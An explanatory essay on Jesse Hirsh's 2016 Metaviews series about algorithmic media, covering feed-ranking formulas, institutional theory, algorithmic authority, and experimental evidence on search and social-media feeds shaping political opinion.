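# Jesse Hirsh on algorithmic media and algorithmic literacy

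## What does Jesse Hirsh mean by algorithmic media, and where does the idea come from?

Algorithmic media are media in which algorithms make, select, order or distribute what people see, such as the Facebook feed, Google's search results and YouTube's suggested videos. An algorithm is a set of steps for calculating, sorting or processing data. Jesse Hirsh, a Canadian researcher, broadcaster and speaker, writes about these systems in a newsletter called Metaviews. Hirsh argues that the software that ranks and recommends content is itself a medium, like newspapers and television, and that it gives the companies that run it power over public discussion. Hirsh also argues that citizens of a democracy need to be able to see and question that power. The fullest statement of this argument is a series of eight posts that Metaviews published between 8 and 27 December 2016.

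Hirsh came to the subject by way of Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian media theorist who taught at the University of Toronto. According to a University of Toronto (2012) event page, Hirsh studied at the university's McLuhan Program and had a weekly technology column on CBC Radio, Canada's public broadcaster. Speakers usually supply such biographies themselves, but in the Toronto Star's *Prisoners of the web* (2011), a lecturer whose media course Hirsh had taken some fifteen years before also remembered them as the youngest member of the Marshall McLuhan Centre. Hirsh later completed a master's degree on algorithmic media at Ryerson University (now Toronto Metropolitan University), according to an author note at ITBusiness.ca. Hirsh's newsletter Metaviews ran daily from 2019 to 2022. In autumn 2024, Hirsh announced its return, with authority as the new theme, in *Issue 45* of its sister newsletter,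 Eco Punks Gazette.

### How a feed gets its order

A ranking system is software that sets the order of items in a feed or a list of search results. It scores each candidate, such as every post a person's friends have made since that person last logged in, and puts the highest-scoring items at the top. A recommendation system predicts what a person will want and offers it to them, often from sources they never chose to follow. The two overlap, since both usually depend on predicting how a particular person will react to a particular item.

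Facebook's early formula, EdgeRank, is long out of use, but it is simple enough to work by hand. The Next Web's *Everything you need to know about Facebook's EdgeRank* (2011) explained its ingredients. Affinity measures how often a user likes, views, clicks or comments on what a given person or page posts. Content weight depends on the kind of item and the kind of reaction: a photograph seemed to count for more than a line of text, and a comment for more than a like. Time decay shrinks the score as the item ages. Facebook's name for each interaction with an item, including the act of posting it, was an "edge". The formula multiplies the three numbers for every edge and adds up the results:

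score = sum over all edges of (affinity × content weight × time decay)

Amina and Ben are two invented users who follow the same three sources. To keep the sum short, each post has only one edge, the act of posting.

| Post | Content weight | Time decay | Amina's affinity | Amina's score | Ben's affinity | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's wedding photograph | 3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.35 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
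| Local newspaper's link to a story on a council vote | 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.9 | 1.44 |
| Lee's status update | 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

Amina sees the wedding first, then Lee's update, then the council vote. Ben sees them in exactly the opposite order.

Now suppose the company cuts the weight of links from 2 to 0.5. Ben's score for the council story falls from 1.44 to 0.36, and Lee's update moves to the top, although neither Ben nor the newspaper has done anything differently. Affinity comes from users' own behaviour, but someone at the company chooses the weights, and Hirsh's argument depends on that choice.

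In the first years of Facebook's feed, staff adjusted by hand which stories it favored. MarTech's 2013 article *EdgeRank Is Dead* quotes the Facebook executive Chris Cox on how he and a colleague would turn photos up a little and other stories down a little, often in response to angry emails. By 2013 the company had moved to machine learning, in which software derives its own numerical settings from examples. Lars Backstrom, the engineer in charge of ranking, estimated that the model contained as many as 100,000 of these settings, called weights.

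Facebook (2021) later described the successor in some detail. For each user there are, on average, more than 1,000 candidate posts a day. A lightweight model cuts these to about 500. Larger models then estimate how likely the user is to like, comment on or share each post, and a last pass breaks up runs of the same type of content. The main score is a weighted sum:

V = w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + … + wₖYₖ

Each Y is the predicted value for one action, such as a like or a share, and each w is how much that action counts, so the formula still uses weights, though in a new form. Facebook surveys users about which interactions they found meaningful and uses the answers when it combines the predictions. This is more defensible than reading angry emails, though the company still decides what to ask and how to use the answers.

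### The definition and the 2016 series

Hirsh opened the series with *Algorithms as Media* (2016), which calls an algorithm "a recipe for calculating, processing, or sorting data". Hirsh writes that algorithms, as media, automate the making of media and also influence media that people still make by hand.

Hirsh's claim about automation concerns platforms that make publishing easier, not software that writes articles, as readers today might assume. His examples in Metaviews' *Why Democratic Publics Matter in the Age of Algorithms* (2016), the second post, are Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube, whose tools take over much of the skilled labour of production so that anyone can publish at once. The same platforms then find each creator an audience. The claim about influence is broader. When an editor words a headline to do well in search results, an algorithm has influenced the journalism, even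 if a person typed every word.

The breadth of this definition makes it less clear. Hirsh's plan for the series counts Netflix, Uber and Bitcoin as algorithmic media, but it takes some effort to see a taxi service or a currency as a medium in the way a newspaper is. The idea is clearest where an algorithm stands between people and what they read or watch.

The plan starts with publics, groups of people who gather around an issue or a medium to discuss what affects them. It then covers institutions, in the sociological sense of lasting rules and routines that guide behaviour, followed by audiences. Under audiences, Hirsh discusses automodernity, the thesis that people embrace automation to gain autonomy, and immediately asks, "Yet is that really the case?" Later posts deal with the biases of platforms and the authority people grant to algorithms. The plan also includes predictive policing,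 the use of software to forecast crime, as a case that calls for regulation. The series ends with public policy and a call for research on transparency.

Hirsh begins by arguing that hidden algorithms reduce or remove the accountability of media, borrowing the phrase "black box society" from the legal scholar Frank Pasquale. Comparison with older media gives the argument some force, because someone libelled by a newspaper can read the article and sue, while someone whose feed never showed a story about the local council has no way of knowing there was anything to complain about.

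Hirsh also rejects the belief that algorithms are objective because they are mathematical. He argues that they are "inherently subjective" because people make them. The Amina and Ben example partly supports this. The multiplication is correct whether links have a weight of 2 or 0.5, so it can't determine which weight to use. But "subjective" is imprecise, because people can have good or bad reasons for the weights they choose.

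Hirsh's boldest opening claim is that machine learning threatens to put algorithms "beyond the realm of rational explanation". As evidence, they report that Google cannot explain how some of its own algorithms operate. The claim combines two different problems, company secrecy and the difficulty of explaining a trained network. Facebook's engineers could explain in general terms what their system predicts and how it combines the predictions, but it is much harder to give a readable reason why a large neural network scored one post slightly above another. A company chooses to keep its weights secret, and a law could reverse that choice, but a trained network would remain hard to explain even if all its code were published.

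Hirsh cites Malte Ziewitz, a scholar of science and technology, on the drift of algorithms into "magic and myth". Ziewitz is more cautious in his *Special Issue Introduction* (2015) than the citation suggests. He noticed that people discuss algorithms in a circular way, tending to take opacity as one more sign of influence and power. Hirsh comes close to doing this in his first post. He also compares the embrace of algorithms to the early popularity of cigarettes, which assumes a harm he has not yet shown in the post.

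### Fenwick McKelvey and the origin of the term

Hirsh did not coin "algorithmic media" and does not claim to have. The second post starts from Fenwick McKelvey, a communication scholar at Concordia University in Montreal, whose paper "Algorithmic Media Need Democratic Methods: Why Publics Matter" appeared in the *Canadian Journal of Communication* in 2014. As Hirsh summarises it in Metaviews, McKelvey connects the media's role in informing citizens with the rise of algorithms and the difficulties they pose for democratic publics, and calls for new research methods to make sense of algorithms' influence. Hirsh presents the series as a synthesis of recent research in support of that call, and the post's title nearly paraphrases McKelvey's subtitle.

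Other scholars besides McKelvey were writing about similar ideas. C. W. Anderson's *Deliberative, Agonistic, and Algorithmic Audiences* (2011) had suggested that Demand Media, a company that commissioned articles to match what people searched for, might be the forerunner of an "algorithmic" image of the public. In the same year as McKelvey's paper, Philip Napoli published an article in *Communication Theory* on the production and consumption of algorithmic media. Tarleton Gillespie wrote in *The Relevance of Algorithms* (2014) that people had embraced computational tools as their main media of expression, and were thereby subjecting human discourse to the procedural logic of computing. Hirsh started from nearly the same premise two years later.

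Hirsh and McKelvey emphasize different kinds of software. Much of McKelvey's work concerns software that carries internet traffic. McKelvey (2010), in *Ends and Ways*, written at Ryerson, dealt with the routing algorithms that commercial internet providers had begun to use, and with the demand for network neutrality, the principle that providers should not discriminate unduly between kinds of traffic. McKelvey's *Pandaemonium*, a chapter in a later book, follows the programs that inspect, queue and route packets of data, including those the American provider Comcast used to throttle the file-sharing program eMule. Such software can make one service fast and another nearly unusable without showing anyone a ranked list. But McKelvey (2016), in *No More Magic Algorithms*, also asked what a cultural policy for algorithms could look like, on the occasion of a Canadian summit about "discoverability"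 in broadcasting.

Hirsh focuses on the feed and the search engine, and adds institutional theory, the question about automodernity and a case for regulation to McKelvey's concern with publics. Others have used these ideas too, so Hirsh's contribution is mostly in combining them, along with describing a personalised feed as a "privatized public". Hirsh promised a synthesis, which was probably more useful to a general audience in 2016 than another new term.

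### McLuhan and the charge of determinism

An older part of the idea comes from McLuhan. "The medium is the message", the slogan of *Understanding Media* (1964), means that a medium changes people's lives chiefly through the scale, pace and pattern it introduces, whatever its content. One of McLuhan's examples is the railway, which produced new kinds of cities and work regardless of the freight it carried. Media ecology, the field associated with McLuhan, therefore studies media as environments that shape perception and society.

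Hirsh's first two posts of 2016 never name McLuhan, but their reasoning is recognisably his. In the second, Hirsh goes through the media of earlier periods, from the town square where people met to talk, through printed books and newspapers, to the small number of networks that ran early radio and television. Each arrangement could support only a limited number of publics, and algorithms enormously increase that number. This claim is about the form of the medium and would hold whatever content the feeds carried.

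Hirsh draws explicitly on McLuhan in Metaviews' *The Medium is the Message* (2024), where he applies McLuhan's "tetrad" to artificial intelligence. The tetrad is a set of four questions to ask about any technology: what it enhances, what it makes obsolete, what it retrieves from the past, and what it turns into when pushed to its limit. Hirsh answers that AI enhances the analysis of large amounts of data and makes manual analysis and content creation obsolete. It retrieves the made-to-measure quality of pre-industrial craft, and at the limit it could reverse into an over-reliance that erodes critical thinking. He also applies the tetrad to social media, where connection reverses into isolation. The point about craft is the freshest of these, because it treats personalisation as something old. The reversals are harder to assess because Hirsh offers no cases and no way of telling when a medium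 has reached its limit.

A few months later, Hirsh offered a more concrete version of the idea in Eco Punks Gazette. They suggested that people's relationship with algorithms may have more to do with language than with data, since every search result and feed controls the words a person sees. They compared it to living with a pet, where food is only the data and shared language makes the relationship meaningful.

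McLuhan's ideas are difficult to apply to software. Cheriti, in *McLuhan Today*, a review of McLuhan's theories in the light of AI, finds that the framework underestimates media with "agency-like qualities". Unlike a printing press, a ranking system selects the content it delivers, and does so separately for each reader, so the line between the medium and its content is less clear than McLuhan's slogan requires. This is a good reason to have a separate term for algorithmic media.

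The standard objection to media ecology is that it amounts to technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. The Welsh critic Raymond Williams made this objection to McLuhan's work in *Television* (1974). Williams argued that if a medium has the same effect whoever controls it and whatever they put into it, people can forget about political argument and let the technology run itself. That conclusion would defeat the case for the regulation Hirsh wants.

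Hirsh has sometimes talked like a determinist. According to the Toronto Star, they told a university class in 2011 that everyone was "Fully Under the Control of Technology", after asking the students to treat the talk as a performance meant to provoke. In the 2016 posts, Hirsh takes the opposite position, calling algorithms "a creation of human beings" and saying that their biases often serve the companies that operate them. This answers the charge that technology develops by itself, because ranking systems are built by people with interests, and other people could have chosen different weights. Facebook's history, including Cox's adjustments and the user surveys, supports Hirsh on this.

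It does not answer the charge about effects. Someone can believe that managers chose every weight in the system and still assume that users are passive, which only replaces technological determinism with determinism by management. A proper reply would have to show what people do with a feed, including what they ignore, what they seek out elsewhere, and how their clicks change it. Affinity in the old formula is a small example of users' clicks having that effect. Hirsh asks whether automation really brings autonomy, which leaves room for such a reply but does not supply one.

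Hirsh's emphasis on owners is also in tension with McLuhan. If the medium matters far more than anything its owners do with it, changing the owner or the weights should make little difference, but Hirsh's argument requires it to make a large one. One can reconcile the two by treating each ranking system, with its particular weights and goals, as a separate medium. A feed that rewards comments and a chronological feed would then be different media even if they held identical posts. The 2016 posts allow that reading, but the 2024 essay does not, because it mentions no designers or owners and attributes the influence to "the very nature of AI itself", the kind of explanation Williams objected to.

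## How does Hirsh think algorithms gain power over public discourse?

In the 2016 series, Hirsh argues that cheap publishing splits the public into a vast number of small ones, and that people come to depend on software to find their way among them. The companies that own the software set its rules. Most users don't notice the rules, so they seldom question the results. Hirsh borrows nearly every step of this argument from another scholar.

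### Publics of one

Newspapers and broadcasters were few, so the publics around them were easy to observe, as Hirsh notes in Metaviews. Governments could also hold the outlets' owners to libel law or broadcasting rules. Cheap publishing then led to what Hirsh calls an "explosion of publics", citing a 2009 paper by Langlois and colleagues.

Hirsh concludes that Facebook's news feed gives each user a "privatized public" with a population of one, rather than forming a single public for everyone. These publics merge when users interact, and Hirsh, following the social media scholar danah boyd, thinks they can combine into networks with considerable power.

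Amina and Ben, the two invented users who follow the same three sources, help make sense of a "public of one", even though one person can't gather. If both comment under the story about the council vote, they are in the same public and may argue about it. But the story is at the bottom of Amina's feed, and she may log off before she reaches it. The ranking has made her less likely to join the discussion, though nobody has forbidden her to. Across millions of users, such small differences could determine which private publics ever meet.

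Hirsh sees democratic promise in algorithmic media because more people can report news and take part in debate. But they worry about manipulation, and cite experiments on search results and elections. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Algorithmic Displacement of Social Trust* also describes both benefits and harms. Algorithmic systems have helped scattered people organise against long-standing injustices, but skilled users have exploited the same systems to build support for racist ideologies and conspiracy theories. Hirsh worries mainly about the systems' owners rather than outsiders like these users.

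### Algorithms as institutions

To explain how a sorting program could guide behaviour, Hirsh argues in the third post in Metaviews that algorithms are institutions because they make some actions easy and others hard. Hirsh uses the sociologist Ronald Jepperson's definition of institutions, taken by way of Philip Napoli, which includes informal routines and norms. Queuing at a bus stop is an institution in this sense, though no one wrote the rule down.

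Hirsh's main source here is Napoli, whom he quotes on "the institutionality of algorithms". Napoli means that algorithms facilitate and constrain what both media organisations and their users do and think. He was more tentative about the theory as a whole. The abstract of his *Automated media* (2014) offers it as a "potentially useful" framework for further inquiry, though he had given his working paper the year before a bolder title, *The Algorithm as Institution* (2013).

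Hirsh also credits Christian Katzenbach with the view that algorithms are institutions, which stretches the source a little. In the abstract of *Technologies as Institutions* (2012), Katzenbach writes about technical architectures in general and calls them "essential and shapeable elements of the institutional environment". An element of that environment need not be an institution itself. But "shapeable" is useful to Hirsh, because Katzenbach argues that people contest the development of technology politically. A feed can therefore constrain its users and still be open to change.

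Facebook's feed can work as a set of rules even though its users, unlike drivers keeping to a speed limit, don't know what the rules are. Hirsh's best explanation comes from Taina Bucher, who studied how the feed encourages users to conform to its logic. People post, see what earns likes, and post more of that, so they can learn to follow a rule without being able to state it.

The same thing happens to professionals. Napoli describes algorithms as predictors of demand. Hirsh argues that newsrooms now choose stories partly by what is trending, which gives people who tweet and comment undue influence over the news. Reporters also drop slower ways of finding stories. A later paper, *Isomorphism through algorithms*, uses institutional theory to examine how an organisation like Facebook can make organisations across an industry more alike. This is plausible if every newsroom is trying to satisfy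 the same ranking system.

Seven years after Hirsh's series, three Brazilian professors, Mendonça, Filgueiras and Almeida (2023), developed the institutional view into a full political theory. In the introduction to *Algorithmic Institutionalism*, they argue that algorithms can be institutions to the extent that they frame interactions and induce or constrain behaviour with collective consequences. This is very close to Hirsh's position, but the book has a wider range. Its case studies are security systems, government platforms and recommendation algorithms, according to *Algorithmic Institutions* (2025) by the Brazilian research centre BRaS. The professors examine each system's design, norms, discourses and power relations, so their analysis is more methodical than Hirsh's.

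The legal scholar Edesio Fernandes, in *Book Review- Algorithmic Institutionalism* (2024), likens algorithms to laws because they create rights and obligations, but says they are mostly made without the democratic process that laws go through. Calling algorithms institutions therefore invites the questions people already ask of parliaments and courts, such as who decides and who can object. Farrell and Fourcade also call algorithms "major social institutions".

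Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça have since had to extend the theory to cover AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a person's behalf. In *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'* (2026), they write that these agents are both institutions and actors, since they set the terms of an interaction and also take part in it. In 2016, Hirsh had touched on algorithms that act. His third post describes trading programs that react to false news and cause sudden market falls, and his sixth mentions plans for a corporation that algorithms would staff and control. He doesn't discuss in either post how such an actor differs from a feed that sorts what people see.

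### The attention loop

Hirsh's clearest example of an institution at work is the list of trending topics. A topic gets onto the list because people are talking about it, and its place there leads more people to discuss it.

Suppose people on a site are posting about two stories in their city, a bus strike with 105 posts in the past hour and a school closure with 100. Interest fades, so each story normally gets 80% as many posts as in the hour before. The site lists only the story with the most posts, and listing a story raises that figure to 120%.

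| Hour | Bus strike (listed) | School closure (not listed) | Bus strike if no list existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105 | 100 | 105 |
| 1 | 126 | 80 | 84 |
| 2 | 151 | 64 | 67 |
| 3 | 181 | 51 | 54 |

After three hours the strike has about three and a half times as many posts as the school closure, although it began only 5% ahead. Anyone who reads the list as a measure of what the city cares about will be badly misled. The loop is also easy to exploit, since six fake posts at the start would have put the closure on the list instead.

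The result depends heavily on the size of the boost. If a place on the list raised the figure only from 80% to 85%, the strike would lead by about a quarter after three hours. Hirsh gives no measurement of the boost on any real platform, so the example shows that such a loop can distort attention, but not how much it does.

Hirsh also argues that algorithms are both a response to information overload and a cause of it. The first point comes from Napoli, who writes that algorithms help audiences navigate a complex and fragmented media environment. Hirsh adds that people who rely on sorting end up consuming more, and so need more sorting. Facebook's figure of more than 1,000 candidate posts per user per day fits this argument. Without ranking, few people would follow enough accounts to produce that many posts, because they would have to read them all.

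"Cause" is still too strong. Cheap publishing would also fill a purely chronological feed, much as email fills an inbox. A safer claim is that ranking makes overload bearable and so removes a reason to cut back. *Governance by Algorithms* (Just and Latzer, 2016), which Hirsh cites elsewhere in the post, takes a similar two-way view, in which technology and society change together.

### Does automation make audiences freer?

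In the fourth post, which Metaviews dated 14 December 2016, Hirsh considers why so many users experience feeds as freedom if feeds constrain them. He uses the idea of automodernity, a term from Robert Samuels, who describes "contemporary individuals turning to automation in order to express their autonomy". Hirsh credits Adina Baya with first applying it to media audiences.

Samuels's examples include cars, personal computers and blogs, which combine extensive automation with a strong feeling of personal control. Hirsh focuses on the car, which lets a driver go anywhere. But mass car ownership also created suburbs where people have to drive, and many of them lose hours a day to traffic. Self-driving cars then seem like the solution, so people use more automation to address a problem that automation helped create.

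Hirsh concludes that the freedom is mostly an illusion. Samuels writes of a "heightened sense" of control, but Hirsh replies that people only feel in control. Anyone can start an online community, but the platform controls it legally and technically. Newspaper readers could pick a paper for its politics, whereas people get news from Facebook because it is convenient on a phone. Most have no idea how Facebook decides what is newsworthy. Hirsh accepts the argument, associated with Henry Jenkins, that audiences make their own meanings, but points out that someone who interprets a message freely may still be a target of manipulation.

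Calling this freedom an illusion mixes up at least two kinds of freedom and hides the gain in one of them. Automation has plainly given people more power to publish, as Hirsh says in the same post, but very little power over how the system works. A teenager with a YouTube channel has far more power to publish than a teenager had in 1980, but about as little say over YouTube as over a television network.

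Hirsh also asks how people can choose what they consume if they don't know how the algorithm works. People can still choose from what an algorithm shows them, just as a customer can choose a book without knowing why the shop put it by the door. The bigger problem is what the algorithm never shows them. Hirsh's argument is stronger when it focuses on these omissions, as in the third post, where they write of "not knowing what is not there".

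This ignorance is avoidable. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* disputes the common assumption that these systems are too complicated to understand. Researchers know a lot about how they operate, but that knowledge has not spread widely. This supports Hirsh's description of users as uninformed, and it makes the algorithms less mysterious.

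### Platforms and their owners

In the fifth post, "The Power of Platforms and the Biases of Algorithms" (Metaviews, 16 December 2016), Hirsh asks who benefits. He begins with Tarleton Gillespie's criticism that the word "platform" gives a false impression of neutrality because it suggests a flat surface on which anyone may stand. Hirsh argues that platforms favour their owners' commercial interests. Owners also decide which posts and accounts to delete, and everyone else learns from those decisions what is acceptable.

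YouTube is a clear example of the commercial side of this power. University of Miami's *Behind the feed* (2026) describes research by Robert W. Gregory, Ola Henfridsson and Mareike Möhlmann on how such platforms use algorithms to police, recommend and monetise content. A video maker therefore depends on one company to permit the video, find it an audience and pay for it. Newspaper owners had comparable power over their own reporters, but no owner had it over nearly everyone who wanted to publish.

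Hirsh's other examples fit the claim about owners less well. Hirsh cites Adrienne Massanari's finding that Reddit's design and algorithm implicitly support misogynist cultures, and Latanya Sweeney's research on racial discrimination in online advertising. Reddit's owners might well be better off without the trolls. Advertising software can pick up prejudice from the people who click, in which case the bias comes from society and the company has failed to correct it. Hirsh recognises this source of bias when discussing attempts to build fair algorithms, and adds that those attempts bring in assumptions of their own. But Hirsh uses "bias" for both problems, and they call for different remedies, since a company with no commercial motive could still run a racist advertising system.

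Hirsh is similarly loose about Occupy Wall Street. He reports, citing Gillespie, that Twitter suppressed the movement's hashtag. But a trending list that favors sudden spikes would leave out a topic that people discuss steadily for weeks, even if nobody at the company wanted to suppress it. That would be a design fault rather than censorship, though still a serious one, because people take the list for a picture of public opinion.

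Hirsh also takes from Pasquale the point that algorithms produce scores, and scores produce hierarchies. On Reddit, users with high standing can push their posts to the front page. Hirsh thinks a new elite is forming this way, on criteria that nobody outside the companies can inspect. Hirsh also criticises Pasquale for leaving out the agency people feel when they use algorithms, and the way algorithms create publics. Two days earlier, Hirsh had concluded that this feeling of agency was largely mistaken. The criticism of Pasquale is the nearest the series comes to stating what Hirsh adds to the existing work.

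### From trusted tools to hidden authority

The sixth post, also in Metaviews, is about algorithmic authority, the trust and power that people give, knowingly or not, to an algorithm's output. Clay Shirky, who writes about the internet, popularised the phrase in 2009. His account, which survives in long excerpts in the P2P Foundation's *The emergence of algorithmic authority*, has three stages. First, a system such as Google's search combines many unvetted sources without a human manager approving the result. Second, people come to trust it because it gives good answers. Third, they realise that others in their group trust it too, and they treat a question as settled once someone has looked it up there.

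In 2009, Shirky thought most algorithmic authority was good enough to settle a bar bet, though he expected it to grow. In his account, people know what they are relying on. Hirsh calls this a "visible or consensual" form of authority and argues that feeds have replaced it with a more pervasive one. Citing the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, Hirsh reasons that people think about trust only when they know there is a risk, and many users don't know that an algorithm has chosen what they see.

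"Influence" would be a better word than "authority" for the power of a ranking that people don't know about. Max Weber's definition of authority, as Lustig (2022) summarises it in *Algorithmic Authority*, requires people to see the leadership as legitimate, and they can't regard a ranking as legitimate if they have never heard of it. When Ben reads the council story at the top of his feed, he may trust the newspaper and give no thought to Facebook. Hirsh could reply that Ben trusts the feed as a whole to tell him what is going on, and that this trust covers the ranking even if he can't name it. That seems right for people who use a feed as their main source of news, but doubtful for those who open it to look at wedding photographs.

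Pasquale's answer to Shirky supports Hirsh's argument more. In the P2P Foundation's *Frank Pasquale's Assessment of Algorithmic Authority*, he worries about news in particular, because much of what people want to know has no answer they can check for accuracy. Users can tell whether a search found the right train timetable, but they can't check in the same way whether a feed chose the day's most important story. A feed can therefore gain trust without having to show the good results that Shirky's second stage depends on.

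Hirsh works through three examples of algorithmic authority, and they differ a good deal in who is in charge and why people go along.

Netflix controls its own recommendation engine. Subscribers trust it mainly because it often works, much as Shirky's account would predict, and they notice when it fails. Hirsh adds that Netflix makes its full catalogue hard to browse, so people rely on the recommendations partly because they lack an alternative. Netflix also uses what they watch to decide what to commission next. Hirsh attributes the phrase "Netflix and chill" to the engine's authority, but the phrase is better evidence that people knew the brand.

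Uber also controls its algorithm, which directs drivers and influences how they work. Hirsh calls Uber an algorithmic media company that happens to deal in transport. Passengers trust the app to send a car, but a driver who needs the next fare has good reason to obey it whether or not they trust it. Lustig's definition of algorithmic authority applies to drivers because it includes the power to direct human action, whereas Shirky's concerns sources of information and barely applies.

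Bitcoin differs from the other examples because no company owns it. It is a digital currency whose users' computers keep a shared public record of payments, the blockchain, and check that nobody spends the same money twice. Hirsh writes that its openness "is what leads people to trust and believe it". Lustig, who interviewed and surveyed Bitcoin users, partly agrees. The users preferred algorithms to banks and governments, which they distrusted, but they did not trust the code blindly and saw a need for human judgment alongside it.

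They were right to, because people still control Bitcoin. De Filippi and Loveluck (2016), in *The invisible politics of Bitcoin*, published less than three months before Hirsh's post, distinguish governance by the system from governance of the system. The code determines which payments are valid, but a small core of developers decides what goes into the code. Bitcoin's pseudonymous founder handed control of the code to Gavin Andresen, who shared it with four others. A dispute over the size of each block of transactions then split the community. *Mine the Gap* likewise finds power concentrated in particular sites and individuals that users have to trust implicitly. Hirsh's description of Bitcoin as a "decentralized autonomous organization" leaves out the power these people hold. The code was open to anyone during the dispute, but they could not have learned from it which side would win.

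### Is the concept too broad?

It is still doubtful whether a taxi service or a currency counts as media, and several of Hirsh's own sources had raised similar doubts. Lustig quotes a 2013 paper in which Solon Barocas and colleagues ask whether a text's meaning would change if "algorithm" were replaced with "software", "machine" or even "god". Hirsh cites Barocas's work from the same year, probably the same paper, as a framework for describing how algorithms govern people's lives. According to Nieman Lab, Gillespie has explained how generalising the term "algorithm" can mislead. Shirky admitted that his definition had boundary problems, since people also trust spreadsheets, and suggested that the name might need replacing.

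Hirsh groups Netflix, Uber and Bitcoin together because, he says, each uses data to gain an advantage over its competitors. This fits Netflix and Uber but not Bitcoin, whose record of payments is open to its rivals as well. Lustig also notes that Bitcoin's algorithms don't customise anything for the user. Bitcoin therefore has no personal feed and creates no privatized public, so the first step of Hirsh's argument doesn't apply to it.

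Other parts of the post support a better defence. Hirsh calls Uber a media company because people deal with it through its algorithm, and he describes money as a medium. On this view a medium is whatever people have to go through to deal with one another, which is close to how McLuhan could treat a railway as one. Netflix's algorithm stands between film-makers and viewers, Uber's between drivers and passengers, and Bitcoin's between payer and payee. In each case people act as if the result settles what to watch, who picks up the passenger or who owns the coin. This definition excludes a spreadsheet that someone uses alone, and it answers Barocas because plenty of software never comes between people.

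The defence supports Hirsh's claim about algorithmic authority but does little for his claim about public discourse. People don't use Uber to debate politics, and paying with Bitcoin doesn't change which news they see. To support the claim about discourse, Hirsh needs the examples of Facebook, Google, Twitter and Reddit, where algorithms affect what citizens learn about public affairs.

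## Does ranking change what people think?

Hirsh's argument depends on rankings changing people's opinions as well as what they see. When Hirsh wrote the 2016 series, the best evidence came from laboratory experiments with search results. Researchers have since randomly assigned thousands of real users to different social media feeds. On X, formerly Twitter, they found modest effects on political opinion, but they found none on Facebook or Instagram.

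### Search results and undecided voters

In 2015, the psychologist Robert Epstein and his colleague Ronald Robertson published the experiments that Hirsh cited. They ran five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India, and named the result the search engine manipulation effect. Epstein (2023) later attached the paper to testimony for a US Senate committee.

For each of the first three experiments, the researchers recruited 102 people in San Diego and asked them about Australia's 2010 election, chosen because Americans were unlikely to have a preference. Participants read short biographies of Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, rated both, and said whom they would vote for. They then had up to 15 minutes with a mock search engine that gave everyone the same 30 real results, spread over five pages, but ordered them differently for each group. One group got the results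 favouring Gillard first and those favouring Abbott last, a second got the reverse, and a control group got an order that favoured neither. Afterwards, participants answered the same questions again.

Epstein and Robertson measured the change as a share of the favoured candidate's original support:

shift = (supporters after − supporters before) / supporters before

In the first experiment the shift was 48.4%. If 50 out of 100 people had supported the favoured candidate before searching, about 74 would have supported that candidate afterwards. Three-quarters of the people who saw slanted results showed no sign of noticing the slant. In the second experiment the researchers disguised it by putting one result for the rival in fourth place, and the shift was 63.3%. In the third they moved the rival's result up to third place. Ratings of the candidates still shifted, but the groups no longer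 differed significantly in how they would vote. All these figures are rough because there were so few participants, and the 95% confidence interval for the first runs from about 31% to 66%.

The experiment in India is a better guide to real elections, because its 2,150 participants were deciding how to vote in their own country's 2014 election. The effect there was much smaller. People who saw slanted results were about 12% more likely to favour the promoted candidate, according to Brookings' *Can search results swing an election*. Communications of the ACM reports that the results swayed people more easily if they knew little about the candidates. Participants in San Diego rated their familiarity with the two Australian candidates at 1.4 out of 10, so the San Diego figures are probably near the top of the range.

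A 12% shift among undecided voters is a much smaller shift among all voters. Suppose that 10% of voters are undecided, that 60% of these look the candidates up online, and that they start evenly split. The slanted ranking then reaches 6% of the electorate, including 3% who already lean towards the favoured candidate. Raising that 3% by 12% moves 0.36% of the electorate from one candidate to the other. This changes the margin by about 0.7 percentage points, which could decide a very close election.

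Even this estimate may be too high. Brookings points out that the paper assumes an equally strong effect on every undecided voter. Participants also stated their preference minutes after reading, whereas real voters have weeks to hear from friends, television and the other side. And the experiments don't show that any search company has sorted its results so completely in one candidate's favour.

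Epstein and Robertson have a good reply to the point about the other side. They argue that a candidate can answer a hostile television channel by appearing on another one, but can't counter biased search results in the same way when one company handles most searches. The effect may also build up. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* describes later experiments in which repeated exposure to similar bias had an additive effect, though these too used simulated platforms. The basic laboratory result looks solid, since *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* lists many full or partial replications. But laboratory replications don't measure how much of the effect would survive a campaign.

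Epstein's explanation for the effect supports Hirsh's view of algorithmic authority. Most searches are for simple facts, and the right answer nearly always comes first, so people learn to trust the top result. They then extend this trust to questions such as which candidate is better. In one experiment, Epstein's team put the answers to simple questions at random places in the list, and slanted political results shown afterwards had less influence. This is direct evidence that people's trust in a ranking gives it power over their judgment, which Hirsh mostly asserted.

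### Switching a feed's algorithm on and off

The first large experiments on social media seemed to count against Hirsh. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, gave some users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one. These users saw different political content and engaged less with the platforms, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. Related experiments on Meta's platforms, also published in 2023, found no effect of like-minded content on political attitudes either.

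Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that switching an algorithm off is a poor test of the effect of first switching it on, because the algorithm may already have influenced whom people follow. They therefore tested both changes in an experiment that 4,965 active American users of X completed in the summer of 2023. The researchers randomly assigned each person to X's algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one.

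The table gives the change in percentage points, compared with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
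| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes from switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of those from switching it off were, even though the second comparison included about three times as many people. When Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved opinion 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. That is roughly enough to move someone from the middle of a group of 100 people past five others.

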